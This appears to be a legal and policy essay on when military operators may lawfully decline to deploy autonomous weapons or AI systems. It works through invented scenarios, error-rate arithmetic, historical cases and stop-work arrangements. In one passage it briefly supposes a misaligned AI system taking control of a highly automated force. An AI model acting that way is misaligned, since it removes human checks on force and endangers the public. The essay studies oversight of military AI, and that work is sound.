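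An order that plainly contradicts the conditions of a weapon's approval is probably unlawful, and an operator who refuses it has a reasonable defence. The Manual for Courts-Martial treats a general order as unlawful if it contradicts "lawful superior orders" or exceeds the issuing official's authority. The same reasoning should apply to an individual order from a battalion commander, who has no power to override a directive signed by the deputy secretary of defense.

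Most breaches will be less obvious. If testers tried a munition in temperatures up to 40°C and the afternoon reaches 41°C, few judges would say that the commander had lost the authority to order a launch. The operator may not have seen the approval, which could be classified or more recent than the checklist. Since using a weapon outside its approval is not in itself a war crime, the order is unlikely to count as patently illegal. The inference that the order was lawful would then count against an operator who refused it.

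A German operator would be in a weaker position. Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Strenger Verweis wegen Einfahrens in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich* (2022), a Federal Administrative Court ruling about driving into a closed part of a training ground, refers to orders that are unlawful but binding. An order that ignores a technical regulation may be unlawful and still bind the soldier. Danger may be a better reason to refuse. The lower court's judgment in the same case, published by Gesetze Bayern (2021), lists non-binding dangerous orders among its subjects, though the federal court later overturned it.

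Congress could strengthen the American operator's defence. The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to comply with both Department of Defense policy and the law of war, according to the Arms Control Association. If that became law, an order to use a weapon outside its approval might contradict a statute as well as a directive.

### When the attack would be unlawful

Before an attack begins, people can still check the target, change the weapon or wait. The law therefore requires more of them at this stage than the duty to cancel an attack already under way. Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I has three requirements for those who plan or decide upon an attack:

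- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

An operator who chooses which vehicle to hit is clearly deciding upon an attack. It is less clear that Article 57(2)(a) applies to an operator who only presses the button after a commander has chosen the vehicle. But the bans on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks apply regardless of who planned the attack.

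Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if, among other things, it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Whether a weapon fails this test can depend on where a force uses it. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired unguided Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb from near the limit of their range, a distance at which they could miss by about a kilometre. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rockets could not hit specific targets in these circumstances and that their use in a densely populated area was indiscriminate. Firing the same rockets at a large troop concentration in empty country might have been lawful.

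Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, people who obeyed an unlawful order can escape criminal responsibility only if they had a legal obligation to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and were given an order that was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The article provides a defence for people who obeyed but does not give anyone a right to refuse. It also does not apply everywhere, because some states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, have not joined the court.

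Unlike an order to fire at a crowded market, an order to launch a munition whose software sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks usually isn't manifestly unlawful, even if a careful lawyer would have advised against it. Most war crimes also require intent or knowledge. A commander can therefore break the rules on precautions without the operator committing a crime by obeying, and without the order being one that any soldier would recognise as illegal. In such a case, the operator should raise the problem but may not be legally protected if they refuse.

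An operator needs facts to raise a concern effectively. In the CNAS principles, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, proposes that anyone who operates a weapon with autonomous functions should know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful. Commanders would have to act on evidence that a weapon may not be performing as expected. Work does not propose a right to decline, but an operator who isn't told how often a weapon errs could use his principles to argue for getting that information before the launch.

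### How likely must a wrongful attack be?

No treaty gives a percentage. A weapon's general accuracy is also the wrong number to use, because the chance of hitting a civilian depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose a munition's software flags 95% of the armoured vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles:

| | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles in the search area | 20 | 6 |
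| Civilian vehicles in the search area | 10 | 1,200 |
| Armoured vehicles flagged | 19 | 5.7 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 0.1 | 12 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are civilian | About 0.5% | About 68% |

About one flagged vehicle in 200 is civilian in the desert, compared with about two in three in the town, although the software is the same. If the munition attacks whatever it flags, launching it over the town would be unlawful, because nobody could reasonably believe that a given target was military.

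Attacking a target that has a 50% chance of being a civilian is hard to reconcile with the law of war. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that attackers must not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt, and the Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023.

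Lawyers disagree about how far below 50% the limit lies. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the certainty an attacker needs should vary with the value of the target and the possible harm to civilians. A rocket launcher about to fire on a hospital would justify a greater risk of error than a parked supply truck. Their standard fits how commanders make decisions, but it is harder to apply than a fixed number and easier to interpret too loosely.

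Judges have also been wary of fixed numbers. In 2011, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target in the Croatian town of Knin as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeals judges rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012 because the trial court had not properly explained its basis, and a narrow majority overturned the convictions. A numerical limit for an AI weapon would need support from tests in conditions similar to those in which it would be used.

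The duty to take precautions can make a much smaller risk unlawful. Suppose a munition has a 3% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and a second look from a drone would reduce this to 1%. If the drone needs ten minutes and the target will stay where it is, launching without the second look breaches the duty. If the target is about to fire, the same 3% risk may be acceptable because there is no time for a second look.

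What would replace the declined system also matters. Work warns that strict rules on supervising autonomous weapons could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided ones. In the Second World War, half of the US bombs dropped over Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim point. An operator who declines a munition with a 3% error rate increases the risk to civilians if the replacement is an artillery barrage that is more likely to hit them.

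Even when the target is probably military, the expected harm must not be excessive. If there is a 3% chance of hitting a bus with 20 people on board, the expected harm is up to 0.6 deaths. A commander might accept that to stop an attack on a village but not to destroy an empty truck.

Small risks also add up. Over 100 attacks with an error rate of 3%, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 95%:

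1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A commander who approves the munition for a whole campaign should expect about three wrongful strikes and decide on that basis whether the munition is acceptable. This expectation does not make each attack unlawful, since almost any weapon used often enough can be expected to cause some wrongful strikes.

Often nobody knows the error rate in the conditions where a system would be used. The Pentagon faced this problem with LOCAAS, a munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but according to Work, the department never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

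An operator has a clear reason to refuse if the target is more likely civilian than military, or if the attack would obviously cause excessive harm. At lower risks, whether the attack is lawful depends on which checks are still possible, the target's military value and the alternatives. The commander usually knows more about these, so the operator should report the doubt and press for the missing check before considering refusal.

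### Major Pfaff and the software project

In the best-known case of a soldier refusing to work on military software, German Major Florian Pfaff refused an order in April 2003, weeks after the US-led invasion of Iraq. He had been told to help develop software meant to make the German armed forces more efficient. DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* reports that he considered the war illegal and feared that the work would support it. Germany was not fighting in Iraq, but it let US military planes use its airspace and guarded US bases to free up American troops.

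Pfaff was charged with breaching his duties as a soldier by refusing an order, according to Baudisch (2017) in *Germany v. N*. A military court demoted him to captain in February 2004. Schultz writes in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that Pfaff appealed, as did the military prosecutor, who wanted him expelled from the army. The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him on 21 June 2005.

The court relied on Article 4 of the German constitution, which makes freedom of conscience inviolable. It required evidence that Pfaff's decision was serious, deep and absolutely binding for him, but it did not judge whether the decision was right. It also held that the armed forces should offer a soldier in this position another task that does not conflict with his conscience. Hebeler points out in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten* that the ruling was the first to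 accept that an order can stop being binding because carrying it out would violate a soldier's conscience.

The judges also expressed "grave concerns" about the legality of the war and of Germany's support for it. Schultz stresses that the decision did not rest on these remarks. Pfaff won on grounds of conscience, and the court did not have to rule that the war was illegal.

This helps a German soldier who objects to the purpose of an AI system, even if the soldier works far from any battlefield. Pfaff did not have to prove that his software would be used in Iraq. Someone who sincerely believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill might well meet the test.

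The ruling does not support refusing an order because software might fail. Pfaff objected to what the software might be used for, and would have objected even if it had worked perfectly. The ruling also does not help soldiers elsewhere. The US Manual for Courts-Martial, for example, expressly rules out conscience, religion and personal philosophy as excuses for disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

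To limit the effects at home, the German defence ministry gave its legal advisers internal guidance on handling such refusals, as Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) reports. The ministry wanted to minimise the harm to readiness while still respecting conscience as the constitution requires.

### Is distrust ever enough?

No armed force appears to have a public rule that lets operators decline an AI system just because they don't trust it. Neither the US directive nor the NATO, British and UN texts discussed earlier grant such a right. The White House memorandum of June 2026 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its officers.

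German judges have come closest to ruling on the question, in a case about vaccines. Soldiers may refuse a vaccination only if it objectively poses a considerable danger to their life or health, according to a summary by DGB Rechtsschutz, the legal service of Germany's trade unions. Their own estimate of the risk does not count. The Federal Administrative Court reasoned that the armed forces could not function if each soldier could decide, as in a matter of conscience, whether a risky order was reasonable. The court later upheld the removal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to be vaccinated against COVID-19 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung*, 2025).

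The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because a vaccine endangers mainly the person who receives it, while a faulty weapon endangers other people. Still, a court that won't accept a soldier's own estimate of a danger to himself seems unlikely to accept an operator's unsupported estimate of a software fault.

Civilian employees of the US federal government may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury and that there is no time to get the hazard fixed through normal channels. The rules do not cover military personnel or uniquely military equipment and operations. The right is also limited to dangers employees face in their own work, so it does not extend to harm that their work might do to others.

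There is a case for giving operators something similar. They may be the first to notice that a system behaves oddly in fog or mislabels the local make of lorry. Hall argues that forces in the field will not use an autonomous weapon they don't trust, whatever its designers intended. If so, a formal way to decline would at least let operators state their doubts openly.

The argument against letting an operator decline is that other people rely on the system. If a gunner on a ship switches off the missile defence because of a bad feeling, everyone aboard may die. An enemy could also spread rumours of faults to get units to stop using their best weapons. In the Lieber Institute article on overriding autonomous weapons, Jensen and Sharp assume that states will have reviewed such a weapon and confirmed that it can comply with the law before they field it. If that review was sound, it probably used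 far more data than one operator has.

Giving operators a general right to refuse a system because they distrust it therefore seems unwise for weapons that protect other people. Requiring commanders to answer an operator's specific doubt before launch, when there is time, would have most of the benefits and few of the risks. For attacks that can wait, commanders could go further and let the operator choose the backup.

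The following invented cases show the limits of what operators may lawfully do when they doubt that a system should be deployed. In each, the lawful steps are to ask for clarification, report the doubt, seek legal advice, propose using the backup and, as a last resort, refuse to deploy the system.

### A desert munition ordered into a town

Suppose a munition is approved for open desert and its software has the error rates given above. A captain orders a sergeant to launch it over a town in the mode where it selects its own targets. Six armoured vehicles are somewhere in the town, among 1,200 civilian vehicles.

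1. The sergeant asks whether the captain knows that the approval covers only open desert, and whether a newer one exists. Perhaps the captain meant the mode in which the operator approves each target.
2. She reports the specific problem, which is that the software is likely to flag about twelve civilian vehicles, and asks the command post to log it.
3. She asks for the legal adviser, who can judge whether the attack would be indiscriminate, and for someone who can confirm the terms of the approval.
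4. She proposes using a drone to find the vehicles and a guided shell to hit each one after a person has identified it, or waiting until the column leaves town.
5. If the captain still insists on the self-selecting mode, she refuses.

Her refusal is lawful because about two-thirds of the vehicles the munition flags would be civilian. This danger to civilians obliges her to refuse, while the missing approval only supports her case.

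If the captain agrees that a person will identify every vehicle before the munition attacks, most of that danger disappears. The mission is still outside the approved conditions, so the sergeant should ask for a decision from a headquarters with authority over the approval. If that headquarters confirms that the use is permitted, she should launch. If the captain won't ask, she can refuse on the ground that he is exceeding his authority, but a court may disagree.

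### A failed sensor self-test

A crew is preparing a munition to attack a parked radar truck when the munition's camera fails its built-in self-test. The checklist forbids a launch after a failed test. The lieutenant is in a hurry and tells the crew to launch anyway.

The crew first asks whether the lieutenant has seen the failure message and whether there is time to repeat the test. Suppose 1% of these munitions have a faulty camera, and the test catches 95% of faulty ones but also fails 2% of good ones. After one failure, the chance that the camera is really faulty is about 32%:

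(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

After a second failure, it is about 96% if the two results are independent. The crew reports both results with the error code. A weapons technician can explain the code, and the legal adviser can say whether the safety rules allow an exception. The obvious backup is another munition from the rack.

If the lieutenant rejects the replacement and nobody with the necessary authority has waived the rule, the crew may decline to launch the faulty munition. They may do so because the checklist is an order from a higher authority and the truck is not about to move. If a camera fault could also send the munition into nearby houses, the duty to take precautions gives the crew a stronger reason to decline.

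When a missile is thirty seconds from a ship and the ship's last interceptor is faulty, the crew has no time for most of the steps. If the fault only makes a hit less likely, and a miss would fall into empty sea, the crew should report the fault and obey the order to fire, because refusing would remove the ship's remaining chance of stopping the missile without protecting anyone.

### An untested software update

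A contractor installs a new version of the target-recognition software on a unit's loitering munitions. The operator finds no record that the new version was tested. The next morning, his commander orders a launch in the mode that lets the munitions select their own targets.

1. The operator asks whether anyone has tested this version. The record may exist and simply not have reached the unit.
2. If nobody knows, he reports the version number and the missing record. US policy requires tests after a software change.
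3. The legal adviser and the programme office check whether the existing approval covers the update or the change is large enough to need a new senior review.
4. The operator proposes going back to the previous version or using the mode in which he approves each target. The unit could also run the new version on 60 stored pictures with known contents. If it makes no serious mistake, the unit can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar pictures is below 5%. This is useful but does not replace the official tests.
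5. If the commander admits that there have been no tests and still orders a self-selecting attack near civilians, the operator should refuse.

In the last step, there is no reasonable basis for believing that the weapon will pick out military targets, and safer options are available. The law is less certain far from civilians, where the operator's main argument is that the commander has no authority to skip the tests. If the commander says that the tests took place, the operator can normally rely on that and has to launch, unless he has evidence that they didn't.

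The old version is not always safer. If the update fixes a known tendency to mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles, the unit may do best to use neither version until someone has tested the new one.

### General unease about a model

An analyst has to use a new language model to summarise reports on possible targets. She has read about AI producing false intelligence in other units and doesn't trust the model. She knows of no fault in this version, the task is within its approved use, and a person checks every summary before a commander sees it.

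An operator who doubts a model's summaries can ask what testers tried the model on and how often it was wrong. When she reports her doubt, she should include details that someone can check, such as that two of the eight summaries she read gave the wrong date. A legal adviser will probably tell her that she has no ground for refusing. As a backup, she can propose that analysts write one summary in ten by hand and compare it with the model's version.

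If her supervisor still tells her to use the model, she has to. Refusing would be disobedience in the United States and Britain. In Germany, she would need a decision of conscience like Pfaff's to refuse lawfully, and doubt about the quality of a summary does not count as one.

An order to use the model does not oblige an operator to accept its output. If a summary describes a building as a barracks and a recent photograph shows a playground, she should reject the summary and tell the commander why. She should also refuse any order to pass the summary on as verified, which is separate from the order to use the model.

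## Do people decline in practice, and what happens when they do?

The invented sergeant who refuses to launch a munition over a town knows the error rates, has time to ask questions and can suggest a safer weapon. People in real operations have often known less and had more to lose. No armed force appears to publish how often its members decline to use a system, so the evidence comes from a few famous cases, surveys, experiments in other fields and press interviews.

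### What Petrov did in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where his team monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected. He could not launch anything himself, and he did not defy an order to fire, because nobody gave him one. He told the BBC in 2013 that he called army headquarters and reported a system malfunction, so he rejected the computer's conclusion and passed on his own. Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute article, instead cite him as having declined to report the launch, and Keating describes the case in much the same way.

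He doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and the operators of ground-based radars saw nothing. Still, he later put the odds that it was false at about 50-50, and he had to wait more than twenty minutes to find out that he was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

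Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping the log properly. It is unclear what would have happened if he had confirmed the alert, since officers above him could have doubted it too. The case is good evidence that a person with a second source of information and some discretion can stop a machine's error from spreading, but it is little evidence of how often people do so.

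### What service members say they would do

Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US service members in June 2025. 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and about 80% recognised a duty to disobey unlawful orders. When asked to describe such an order in their own words, respondents most often mentioned harming civilians (26%).

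These answers mostly concern flagrantly unlawful orders. Few people would probably think of their duty to disobey if they were ordered to launch a munition that nobody had tested in snow.

In 2006, a US Army mental health team anonymously surveyed more than 1,700 troops in Iraq, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a member of their own unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Reporting a comrade differs from refusing an order, but both require troops to go against people they depend on.

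What people say they would do can also differ greatly from what they do. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were about to do it when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 21 student nurses, all said they would refuse.

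In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with nurses who knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not comply with the order for an overdose. Neither experiment involved soldiers, and both were small, but the difference suggests that knowledge and a chance to consult someone matter at least as much as courage. An operator who knows how a munition fails and can call the legal adviser is more like the second group of nurses.

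### Twenty seconds per target

The Israeli intelligence staff who worked with Lavender, the system that marked suspected Hamas members, seem to have had little knowledge or time. *+972 Magazine* and its partner Local Call interviewed six intelligence officers for an April 2024 report. The officers said the army approved using Lavender's lists about two weeks into the Gaza war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct.

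Some officers said that from then on they mainly checked that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. One officer described doing dozens of these 20-second checks a day. The sources also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

The check they described could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who had been given a fighter's old phone. If 10 of every 100 names are wrong and 9 of those 10 are men, the check removes only one of the 10 errors. Spending a full minute on the same check would not catch the other nine.

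The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, because staff under pressure may skip independent checks that the rules require. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the records, so the 20-second figure describes what some staff experienced and may not be an average.

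None of the published accounts describes an officer who declined to use Lavender because of its error rate, but Israeli intelligence staff have refused duties for other reasons. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, said they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians in the occupied territories, and the army dismissed them from the reserves. Like Major Pfaff in Germany, they objected to the purpose of the work. People may find it easier to refuse work they are sure is morally wrong than to refuse because of technical doubts they cannot check.

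### The dispute over illegal orders

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of the US Congress who had served in the military or an intelligence agency posted a video telling service members that they can and must refuse illegal orders. At the time, US forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government said were carrying drugs, but the video did not mention a specific order. Haley Fuller of Military.com thought this omission made the video misguided, because troops who have to judge an order's legality take a considerable personal risk and need concrete examples.

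Two days later, President Trump wrote that the six should be arrested and put on trial, and called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death", according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's 'Seditious Six' prosecution post and the lawmakers' replies* (2026). The FBI contacted the six lawmakers to arrange interviews. The Pentagon focused on Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*, he was the only one of the six it could discipline, because military retirees remain subject to military law and can be recalled to active duty.

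On 5 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pension. Kelly sued a week later. On 10 February, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict any of the six, and two days later Judge Richard Leon stopped the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while his suit continues.

Hegseth had relied on the principle that service members have weaker free-speech rights because armed forces depend on obedience and discipline. In *Kelly v. Hegseth* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Judge Leon declined to extend that principle to retired officers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he also indicated Hegseth might have had a case against an active-duty officer.

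The Pentagon appealed on 24 February, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026). Seventy-three former military leaders supported Kelly in a brief to the appeals court. They argued that the duty to refuse unlawful orders is settled law, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*, a summary by one of the groups that represented them. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that two of the three judges seemed to lean towards Kelly at the hearing on 7 May. The government argued that Kelly's later criticism of military operations showed that he had really been urging troops to disobey lawful orders. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that he had never said that, according to Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly*.

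The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so Leon's order still seems to protect Kelly. On 12 November, Trump again demanded to know whether the six would face charges, according to Raw Story's *Fuming Trump resurrects demand for 'Seditious Six' Dem lawmakers to be charged* (2026). The Dispute Index reports that prosecutors did not say whether they would try again to charge them.

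The case concerns what a retired officer may say about refusing orders. It has not changed the legal grounds for refusal, and it would give little protection to an active-duty operator who made the same video. But an operator who sees the Pentagon try to demote a senator for describing the law could reasonably conclude that raising a doubt is dangerous. Just Security also discusses reports that the Navy secretary lost his job after he refused to defy the court order and punish Kelly. If they are accurate, declining an order had career consequences even though a judge had blocked it.

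No public data shows whether refusals rose or fell after the video. The Orders Project, which offers service members free legal advice, reported more calls in late 2025, some of them from staff officers involved in planning the boat strikes. Asking a lawyer is much safer than refusing an order, so most service members who have doubts may do no more than that.

### Arrangements that make declining workable

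Pilots, oil workers and sailors also have to stop work that their superiors want to continue. Their employers have tried to make this easier by setting the procedure in advance.

| Arrangement | Who may stop | Who may restart | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an airliner before take-off (US) | The captain, or the dispatcher who plans the flight | An authorised mechanic certifies any repair, then captain and dispatcher must both agree | Federal law bars airlines from retaliating against staff who report safety violations |
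| "Red X" on a US military aircraft | Maintenance staff who find a dangerous fault | An authorised inspector | Nobody may order the aircraft to fly until the inspector clears the mark |
| Stop-work authority on US offshore rigs | Anyone who sees an imminent danger | The person with ultimate authority on the rig, who must document the decision | Federal rules require that people can stop work "without fear of reprisal" |
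| "Knock it off" call in air combat training | Any participant | The flight leader, after everyone has acknowledged the call | Training rules treat it as a safety call |
| Training time-out in the US Navy | Any trainee or instructor | The instructor, after dealing with the problem | Instructors must explain the right before high-risk training |
| Two-person rule for launching US nuclear missiles | Either officer in a launch crew, by not taking part | Other crews can still carry out the order | None for refusing a valid order |

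The red X may be the best model for military AI. It applies to a particular aircraft, so a mechanic does not have to defy anyone, and the squadron can usually fly another one. A unit could mark an untested software version the same way. The commander in the earlier example would then have no authority to order a launch with that version until a qualified tester had cleared it, so the operator would not have to argue with him.

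The Navy introduced its time-outs after a trainee, Lee Mirecki, died in 1988. Instructors at a rescue-swimmer school in Florida had forced him back into the pool after he tried to quit. Time-outs suit exercises because stopping does little harm. In combat, a time-out could leave soldiers without support, so a force would have to limit time-outs to attacks that can wait.

People who have the authority to stop do not always use it. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, found that airline pilots go ahead and land in about 97% of unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits. Most airlines require pilots to break off such an approach, and many promise not to punish them for it. The landing nearly always goes well, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule.

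Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop unsafe work before the rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. In a survey weeks earlier, only about half of those interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal. The federal stop-work rule for offshore rigs came after the disaster. Good evidence that the rule has reduced accidents is hard to find, partly because serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison.

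How leaders respond to a disruptive stop probably matters more than the written rule. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm (1995) describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck, which showed those watching that honestly reporting their own mistakes would not end their careers.

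While training to launch nuclear missiles in 1973, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The US Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The two-person rule was meant to stop one officer from launching a missile without authority, but it gives neither officer a recognised way to question an authentic order.

A second person also adds little if both rely on the same evidence. Alain Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 hospital studies of two nurses checking a medicine before giving it, and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors. Two targeting officers who look at the same screen could easily make the same mistake.

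Seeing others refuse can make it easier to refuse. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock when an experimenter told them to continue. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, only 4 of 40 went that far.

### Torges's argument about automated forces

Torges argues that soldiers' ability to refuse orders protects a country even if they rarely use it. An army carries out a large order by breaking it into smaller ones. "Take the island" becomes a course for a ship, a loading plan for landing craft and a target for a gun crew. People at each step normally obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is clearly illegal. The whole force therefore doesn't automatically carry out a corrupt or mistaken order.

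Automation removes these people one level at a time. Drones first replace the pilots in a formation, leaving one crewed aircraft in command. Once a lead machine can divide up the mission itself, it replaces the officers who assign tasks to each drone. In the extreme case, one person at the top controls a force in which nobody else can object. A foreign hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to control only that one point. Torges argues that the danger grows well before this stage, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

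One objection is that refusal is too rare to count as a safeguard. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through five levels of command, and the officer at each level has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one of them refuses is about 23%:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A person's refusal is a weak barrier, but it is better than none. It is weaker still when the leader can get someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison, and other officers led the army in.

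Refusals work better when they spread or when a delay is enough. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers managed to meet and vote the declaration down within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Many of those soldiers just moved slowly, so a count of formal refusals would have missed most of the resistance.

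Another objection is that human judgment can cause deaths when the system is right. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, has published arguments on both sides. Its *Designing Lethal Decisions* questions whether one person under pressure has better priorities than a system that consistently applies doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical limits. Like Cummings, it places control mainly before the attack, in this case at the design stage, and it expresses doubt that live oversight can reliably make up for a bad design.

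Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, wants to keep people in charge of lethal decisions in close combat, but his own experience shows how human judgement can fail. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Nobody declined to fire, because "every input I had pointed in the same direction". Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions.

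These points are strong reasons not to rely on a human veto for each shot, but they are weaker objections to Torges's argument. Ramos's men made an honest mistake about where the enemy was, while Torges is mainly concerned with orders that are corrupt from the start, such as an order to arrest a parliament. A soldier doesn't need good sensor data to recognise that such an order is corrupt. A missile-defence gun could therefore run automatically without much of the danger he describes, provided that no single person could turn thousands of such weapons against the country's own government.

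Commanders also need predictable forces. If each unit decides for itself whether to join an attack, those that do advance may die without support. Torges agrees that an army without general obedience would act at cross-purposes. His narrow proposals include requiring more than one party to approve the use of a large force, and letting subordinate people or systems refuse on limited grounds such as illegality. Commanders can plan around a short list of forbidden orders more easily than around unpredictable refusals.

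Software could also apply such a list, perhaps more consistently than frightened soldiers would. But ten thousand drones running the same program provide only one judgment, and anyone who can change the program can remove the refusal from all of them at once. Torges expects commanders to resist these checks because they limit commanders' own power, whereas protection against hackers preserves it. A legislature may therefore have to require the checks.

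### Two errors, one of them hard to see

An operator can mistakenly deploy a bad system or reject a good one. Deploying a bad system tends to leave evidence, such as a destroyed house, a grieving family and perhaps an investigation. A rejected system never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have worked.

In an invented example of how this distorts the record, a force plans 1,000 missions with a munition that would hit the wrong target in 50 of them. Operators decline 30 of those 50 and 40 of the 950 that would have gone well.

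| | Would have hit the wrong target | Would have gone well |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 20 | 910 |
| Declined | 30 | 40 |

The force's records show 20 wrongful strikes and 70 declined missions. They do not show that 40 of those 70 refusals were mistakes.

Suppose the commander responds to the 20 strikes by telling operators to be more careful. They now decline 40 of the 50 bad missions and 200 of the good ones. The munition's wrongful strikes fall from 20 to 10, but artillery has to carry out the 170 additional missions that operators declined. If artillery hits the wrong target 8% of the time, it causes about 14 wrongful strikes, so the total rises by about four. The change still looks like a success in the munition's records, because the extra deaths appear in the artillery's.

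Rejecting a good system leaves evidence when an attack it was supposed to stop gets through. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, a mistake investigators could see because the missiles hit. After commanders effectively withdrew Patriot from the 2003 war, no more ballistic missiles came, so that decision left no comparable evidence.

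Famous refusals are also a biased sample. Petrov is remembered as a hero because the warning he dismissed was false. An officer who dismissed a real warning would be remembered very differently, and one who dismissed a sound target recommendation would probably be forgotten.

A force can recover some of the missing evidence by saving the sensor data and the operator's reason whenever an operator declines a system. Engineers can later run the data through the software with no weapon attached and compare its choice of target with what reconnaissance or ground troops found. This won't work for every mission, because vehicles move and the software might have flown a different route, but it would still show whether operators who distrust a munition in fog are usually right. Reviewers should check some uneventful launches in the same way, since a munition that picked the wrong truck and then missed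 it may not appear in any accident report.
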